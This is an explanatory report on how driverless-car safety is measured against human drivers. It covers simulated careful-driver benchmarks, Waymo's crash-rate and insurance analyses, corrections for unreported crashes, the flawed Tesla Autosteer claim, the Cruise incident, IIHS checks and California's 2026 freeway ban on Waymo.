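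The system must also avoid collisions that are reasonably preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation defines these by the simulated performance of "a skilled and attentive human driver" in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. The system should avoid any collision that the model driver avoids. If the model driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, and the system need only make it less severe.

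The model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to respond. It then brakes at 0.774 g, or about 7.59 metres per second squared. Suppose a slower car cuts in and the gap to it is closing at 10 metres per second:

distance before braking = 10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 metres

distance while braking = 10² ÷ (2 × 7.59) = 6.6 metres

gap needed = 11.5 + 6.6 = 18.1 metres

The collision is preventable if the car cuts in 20 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 15 metres ahead. The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately. If they took half a second, avoiding the collision would require about 2.4 metres more.

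Almost two-thirds of the 18 metres goes by before the model brakes, so the two reaction times largely determine how strict the standard is. A system that reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked equally hard would need only 9.6 metres. For gaps between about 10 and 18 metres, it could avoid a collision that the regulation would allow. A human standard can therefore be too lenient for a machine in situations where machines have an advantage.

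The model also represents a driver's competence better than a driver's care, because the simulated driver does nothing until they perceive a risk and then brakes fully. A careful driver might notice the other car drifting towards the lane and ease off early. If that reduced the closing speed from 10 to 7 metres per second before the cut-in, the driver would need a gap of only 11.3 metres. Regulation 157 has a second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, whose developers wanted to represent this kind of anticipation.

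Another difficulty is that the regulation reduces each situation to a few numbers, such as speeds and distances. Two cars can cut in at the same average speed, one moving over steadily and the other hesitating halfway, and a driver might react to them at different moments. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* criticises the regulation for assuming particular simplifications "without further consideration". It tests these simplifications by running driver models on events recorded in real traffic and on simplified versions of the same events.

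### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, built its own computer model of a driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". The simulated driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its reaction time varies with the situation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that people react quickly if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly if a danger develops gradually.

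The model estimates reaction time from how long the evidence of danger takes to build up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule were 0.3 seconds plus half the build-up time. The model would respond in 0.5 seconds to a danger that became clear in 0.4 seconds, and in 1.3 seconds to one that took two seconds. The model then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, reaching full force in about 0.28 seconds, and it can also swerve. Waymo based the braking figures on human crashes and near-crashes.

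In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, four Waymo researchers, including Scanlon and Kusano, compared the model of a careful driver with Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal crashes. They wrote the study in 2022, and it was due to appear with its results unchanged in April 2026, as a technical paper of SAE, an engineering society.

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then excluded crashes that did not suit the software, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72.

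In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided every collision without emergency braking or swerving. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond to the unexpected action. It avoided 20 of those collisions through ordinary caution, and another vehicle hit it from behind in three. The remaining 16 required emergency action, and the researchers reran these with the model driver taking over at the critical moment.

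| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on collisions avoided, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Junction collisions avoided, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions avoided comes from two cases, too few to show that either is better at avoiding collisions. The injury results are stronger evidence, because in all six cases where the model crashed, the software either avoided the collision or had a less dangerous one. If the two were equally good, six out of six would happen about 3% of the time.

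The main objection is that Waymo built both the software and the model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which describes how the company uses the model as a pass mark, states that adjusting the model's parameters changes how strict the test is. If Waymo made the model 0.3 seconds slower, the model would need another three metres in the cut-in example and would be easier to beat. Nothing suggests that Waymo chose a slow model to make its software look better. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driver so consistent that no such driver exists in the human population, and they assumed unusually long processing delays in the software, which made its task harder. But a regulator that accepted this kind of evidence should choose the parameters itself, or have somebody independent do it.

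The model starts each emergency from the situation Waymo's software was already in. This isolates the emergency response, but it also hides the software's earlier mistakes. If the software approached a blind corner too fast, the model would arrive at the same speed, both might crash, and the result would count as a tie. In one simulation, the model had a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit. Waymo's software, and therefore the model, was travelling at the limit.

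The scenarios also all come from crashes between human drivers. They test whether the software can cope with a driver who runs a red light, but not whether it will make mistakes that no person would. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers need other tests to find such failures.

### Checking the models against real drivers

Anyone who uses a model driver as the human baseline also needs evidence that it drives like a careful person. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) tested the two models in Regulation 157 on 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. The recordings came from SHRP2, an American study that filmed volunteers' everyday driving. The researchers put each model in the human driver's position and compared its response with the driver's.

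Both models behaved rather differently from the volunteers, and one generally braked later. The volunteers avoided a crash in all 38 cases. If a model crashes in one of them, the regulation's method will classify the collision as unpreventable, even though an ordinary driver prevented it, and an automated system will be excused for having it. If a model brakes too early, the method will instead hold systems to a standard that careful people don't meet.

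The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a sample of near-crashes excludes drivers who reacted too slowly and crashed. The volunteers in the sample were therefore probably quicker, or luckier, than typical drivers in the same situations. Even so, they were not selected for careful driving, so calling a model a careful driver does not justify its reacting more slowly than they did.

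The European Commission presented related research to the UN group in October 2026. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2 to test how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead had an AUC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds had an AUC of 0.832 (guessing would give 0.5). These measurements could give early warning of a dangerous fleet. But because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving, most alarms from either measurement would probably be false. The data also, again, contain only crashes by human drivers.

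### What scenario tests leave out

Developers can't test every situation. If a scene has ten features, such as the weather, the speed of each car and the position of a parked van, and each feature can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Model drivers are useful partly because they give developers a clear pass mark for each scenario, but passing many scenarios doesn't establish a crash rate. A car that fails ten of 1,000 scenarios may be safer than a car that fails one, if those ten almost never happen and the one happens every week. To turn test results into an expected number of crashes, a developer also has to know how often each situation occurs on the roads where the car will drive.

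Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that scenario tests also tend to reward a car just for avoiding collisions. A car that braked hard at every shadow might pass them all, but it would be unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to drive behind. They propose judging careful and competent behaviour in individual scenarios and in aggregate, and using the same criteria after the car is on the road. This would combine the behavioural and emergency tests, so that a car could not make up for poor everyday driving with fast reactions.

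Developers can also search for failures instead of replaying known crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite research in which simulated drivers behave aggressively to provoke a collision. Such a search can find situations that appear in no police report, but only ones the simulator can represent. For example, if the simulated cameras never misidentify a pedestrian with a mattress as something harmless, the search cannot reveal that the real cameras do.

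## Crash records of driverless fleets

Once a fleet has driven enough miles, researchers can measure directly how often its cars crash on the roads they use. To compare the fleet with human drivers, they need only the number of crashes and the number of miles driven for each group. Most arguments about driverless safety are about how to choose these numbers.

### Matching roads, places and crashes

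Human crash rates differ greatly between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where it operates, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with four per million miles would have a rate about 40% lower than that of San Francisco's drivers but twice that of Phoenix's. Researchers therefore take human crashes and mileage from the same counties and kinds of road as the fleet's. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People crash more per mile late at night, but Waymo can't match the time of day because official mileage figures are annual averages.

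The type of road can affect a crash comparison as much as the city can. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* re-examined a claim that cars with more automation crashed 43% less often than cars with less. After adjusting for the share of driving on freeways, the difference was 10%.

Crash rates for fleets and human drivers must also count the same thing. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Fleets count their own crashed vehicles, so a fleet exactly as safe as people would have a rate of 3.3. Comparing that with 1.9 would make the fleet look over 70% worse.

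Most studies of driverless fleets count crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, because minor scrapes are poorly recorded and deaths are rare.

Some studies count every crash and others only those the vehicle caused. Counting only crashes the vehicle caused can hide bad driving, even though it seems fairer. If a driverless car brakes hard for a shadow and the driver behind hits it, the driver behind will usually be held legally at fault. Waymo's main analyses count every crash in which something touched the Waymo car, regardless of fault. This matches police data, which leave out vehicles that nothing touched, but it excludes a crash between two other cars that swerved around a stopped Waymo.

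### Correcting for unreported crashes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including many that an ordinary driver would not report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police.

Suppose police records show two injury crashes per million miles for a city's drivers, and a driverless fleet reports 2.5. The fleet looks 25% worse. But if the police hear of only 68% of human injury crashes, then:

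true human rate = 2.0 ÷ 0.68 = 2.94 per million miles

The fleet is now 15% better. If only 15% of the city's injury crashes went unreported, the human rate would be 2.35 and the fleet would be 6% worse. The result therefore depends on the city's under-reporting rate, which nobody has measured. Waymo applies the national figure of 32% and acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places.

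The correction matters most when the fleet's crash rate is close to the human rate. Waymo's latest rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, covered Waymo's first 7.1 million miles without a driver. They found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers had. When they counted crashes with any damage at all, Waymo did significantly better in three comparisons but not in three others. They advised caution about these results because the human figures were so uncertain.

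### The 40% claim for Tesla's Autosteer

In January 2017, NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had fallen by about 40% in Tesla cars after the company installed Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane while a driver supervises. The finding concerned driver assistance, not human parity, but it compared crash rates as parity claims do. Claims Journal (2017) called the fall "astonishing" and said Tesla's data allowed "a perfect before-and-after comparison", because many cars had been driven both with and without the software.

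The underlying data were not made public for about two years, according to Autocar. Randy Whitfield of the statistics firm Quality Control Systems then obtained them and found that much of the mileage was missing. NHTSA had counted airbag crashes for all 43,781 cars but had usable mileage for only 14,791 of them. His firm's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) concluded that the 40% fall was an artifact of the missing mileage.

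An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the cars drove 100 million miles before the update, with 100 airbag crashes, and 200 million miles after it, with 200. The rate was one per million miles both times, so the update made no difference. Now suppose the records have lost 40 million of the earlier miles but none of the crashes:

apparent rate before = 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67 per million miles

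apparent rate after = 200 ÷ 200 = 1.00 per million miles

The crash rate seems to have fallen by 40%, purely because some miles are missing.

Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage for both periods, The Drive reported. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* found that the rate of airbag crashes among those cars rose by 59% after Autosteer arrived. This doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars were 13% of the total and may have been unusual. Whitfield's own report added the caution "if these data are to be believed". But the finding does mean that NHTSA had no good basis for claiming a benefit. Others could easily have found the mistake if NHTSA had published the data with its claim.

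### Cruise in 2023

In 2023, Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, published a safety comparison covering its first million driverless miles, most of them in San Francisco. It reported that its cars had far fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and that the difference was even larger for collisions its cars had mainly caused.

Chen and Shladover (2024) reached a different result in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, which compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco using mileage filed with California regulators. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles. Cruise had 58.6 under its pilot permit and 63.9 under its permit to carry paying passengers. One human baseline, for Uber drivers, was 15.5, and another, taken from Cruise's own reports, was 50.5. Most of that difference is probably due to which crashes each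 source counted. Cruise's rates were higher than both baselines, though they were based on only about 750,000 miles.

On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled its software. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

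A crash count includes this event as a single collision that another driver started. It omits the worst part, which was what the car did after it had stopped. A human driver who had just hit somebody would almost certainly have looked for them before moving again.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driverless driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, followed their 7.1-million-mile study and analyzed 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the crash data came from its reports to NHTSA. The human baseline covered everyone driving a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same places, including drunk and distracted drivers. The baseline method comes from an earlier Waymo paper, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *Benchmarks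 for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), which used public police records.

Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries than human drivers did. The largest reduction was at junctions, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers, but some types had so few crashes that the comparison could have missed a modest increase.

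The second source of evidence is insurance claims. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This baseline is harder to beat, though it is not limited to careful drivers. Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault, because people file them against the driver they hold responsible.

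The injury figure is based on only two Waymo injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. Even if the 26 were exactly right, two claims would be compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 72% to 99%. The count could also still rise, because injury claims can arrive years after a crash.

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It again uses the company's reports to NHTSA and a baseline of all local drivers, and it leaves out freeways.

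| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The driverless injury rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, against 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. With counts this large, chance adds little uncertainty. If the human rate is exact, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. In drug-trial terms, this is clear superiority. Most of the remaining doubt is about the human baseline, and the range doesn't account for that doubt.

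Waymo's vehicles had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. That is a 95% reduction, with a range of 85% to 99%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If five of the unknown cases later proved serious, the reduction would fall to 86%.

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers did, so the lower average did not come with more harm to people outside the car. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, compared with 169 for human drivers, and they made up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

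#### Empty cars and changing software

Empty seats can't explain much of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, even though a driverless taxi often travels with nobody inside and so has fewer people to injure. Waymo says that its figures include injuries to anyone involved and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

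Empty trips also add miles without transporting anyone. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty (an invented figure), it would have 0.67 ÷ 0.6, or 1.12, injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is still 70% below the human rate.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis combines years of different software. If the fleet had 0.5 injury crashes per million miles over its first 180 million miles and 1.0 over the next 91 million, the rate would have doubled, but the overall average would be 0.67. There is no sign that this happened. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported an 83% reduction in airbag crashes through 2024 in Phoenix and San Francisco, close to the latest 82%. But a regulator should ask for the rate in each period as well as the overall rate, and Waymo publishes enough data for others to calculate both.

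### Independent checks

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of automated vehicles' crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They removed trivial crashes from the fleet's record instead of adding unreported crashes to the human one. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered were likely police-reportable.

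Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years. With a count of 64, the uncertainty range for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure.

This method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would report. If people reported only 70% of these crashes to the police, the human rate would be 5.8 and the reduction would be 78%.

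City by city, the two analyses agree less well.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

IIHS had little data for Austin, so its result there is weak evidence, but its San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. The studies cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo adjusts its baseline for the districts where its cars drive. San Francisco's drivers may also report fewer minor crashes, which would make them look safer in the IIHS comparison. Whatever the reason, the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the method.

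Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 40% reduction is evidence against the suspicion that Waymo's cars avoid causing crashes by braking in ways that lead other drivers to hit them.

IIHS did its own analysis for the check, but Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. Deliberately hiding injury crashes would be risky, since NHTSA can investigate and the other people involved may go to the police or an insurer. A public authority could verify the mileage, but no American rule requires companies to give it to NHTSA.

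### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have proposed common standards for these studies. In January 2024, specialists from universities, insurers and driverless car companies met in Washington, and some of them wrote 15 recommendations, published by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*. The name stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its main recommendations are that researchers should:

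- make crashes and mileage comparable on both sides;
- choose the assumption less favourable to the automated vehicle when they can't remove a bias;
- measure the uncertainty and state the study's limits;
- describe the fleet precisely, and avoid applying its results to other companies;
- be cautious about drawing conclusions on severe crashes from minor ones.

The checklist also calls for crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, a measure that can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while going from 750,000 to a million, also a gain of 250,000, reduces it by only a quarter.

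Following the first recommendation would have exposed the Autosteer error. But the checklist is voluntary, and employees of Waymo and Cruise helped write it, as did two of the IIHS researchers who later checked Waymo's record. Their involvement is no reason to reject the advice, because most of it is ordinary good practice and much of it makes favourable results harder to get. Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard. The checklist would be more useful if regulators also required companies to publish the mileage that such studies need.

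### Deaths

Waymo doesn't yet claim fewer deaths than human drivers, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

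Human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance at the American average used in that calculation. A fleet with one or two deaths could be safer than human drivers or just lucky. The national average is also a poor baseline for city streets. Waymo's researchers have published local baselines for the 50 largest American urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*. Setting the baselines before the results are known makes it harder for anyone, including Waymo, to pick a convenient one later.

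The low rate of serious injuries is encouraging because serious injuries and deaths share many causes, especially speed. It would be surprising, but not impossible, for a fleet with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death to have more deaths than human drivers. The RAVE checklist warns about inferences like this one, from serious injuries to deaths.

### What a crash rate leaves out

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated cases of cars driving into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The incidents took place on Route 101 and Interstate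 280 in the Bay Area.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the company's second freeway pause of the year.

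Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. If so, the incidents would not have raised its crash rate, even if its published analysis had included freeways. They were still dangerous, because construction crews rely on drivers to stay out of closed lanes, and a car that enters one at freeway speed may kill someone even if earlier cars that did so hit nobody.

The DMV was therefore right not to wait for injuries. The 82% figure does not undermine that decision, because it comes entirely from other roads. Waymo's researchers have prepared human baselines for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, but the company has said that it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and the pause will delay one further.

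Recalls can also reveal faults that an average crash rate hides. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software. In December 2025, Waymo announced another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A recall doesn't show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

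Cars can cause harm without a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Such delays rarely appear in the crash reports that companies must file. A patient who died because an ambulance arrived late would not count as a traffic injury, and it would be hard to tell whether a two-minute delay had caused the death. Human drivers block ambulances too, but no one has counted how often they or driverless cars do so per million miles, so there is no basis for claiming parity on this measure.

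### Average drivers and careful drivers

Waymo has shown better than parity with the average driver on city streets in the places it has studied, with a lower rate of injury crashes. The result holds without the correction for unreported crashes, and IIHS found nearly the same reduction using a different method.

Parity with careful drivers is harder to test because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober, attentive and law-abiding. Without that figure, a crash rate for careful drivers can't be calculated. Waymo says this is why it uses its simulated attentive driver only in tests of individual emergencies.

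American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. If one driver caused each crash, a driver who never caused any, but got hit as often as everyone else, would have about 56% fewer crashes than average. The average human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so by this rough calculation that driver would have about 1.7, two and a half times Waymo's 0.67. Careful drivers also avoid some crashes that other people start, so their true rate may be lower, but to equal Waymo they would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver.

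Waymo therefore probably matches or beats careful drivers at avoiding injuries on these streets, although no study has measured this directly. There is no such evidence for freeways or snow. The British standard also covers obeying traffic rules and responding safely to temporary restrictions, so a fleet that avoids injuries better than careful drivers can still fall short of it, for example by repeatedly entering closed construction zones.

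### Other operators

These results don't automatically apply to other companies, as the gap between Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco shows. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo (including those with a human supervisor on board), 50 for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for all other companies. These counts can't be used to compare safety without mileage, because ten crashes over 200,000 miles is 100 times the rate of ten over 20 million. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies because only Waymo voluntarily published its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

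*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles, across all the companies that report to NHTSA, with the mix for human drivers. If junction crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, the fleets may be relatively good at junctions. But a fleet that had every type of crash twice as often as human drivers would have the same mix, so this method can't test parity.

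The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Tesla is also testing driverless vehicles. IIHS wants a national system for reporting both crashes and mileage, partly because its researchers can't keep reading every crash description by hand as fleets grow. Until companies have to report their mileage, a company with a poor crash record can avoid comparison with human drivers by not publishing its mileage.
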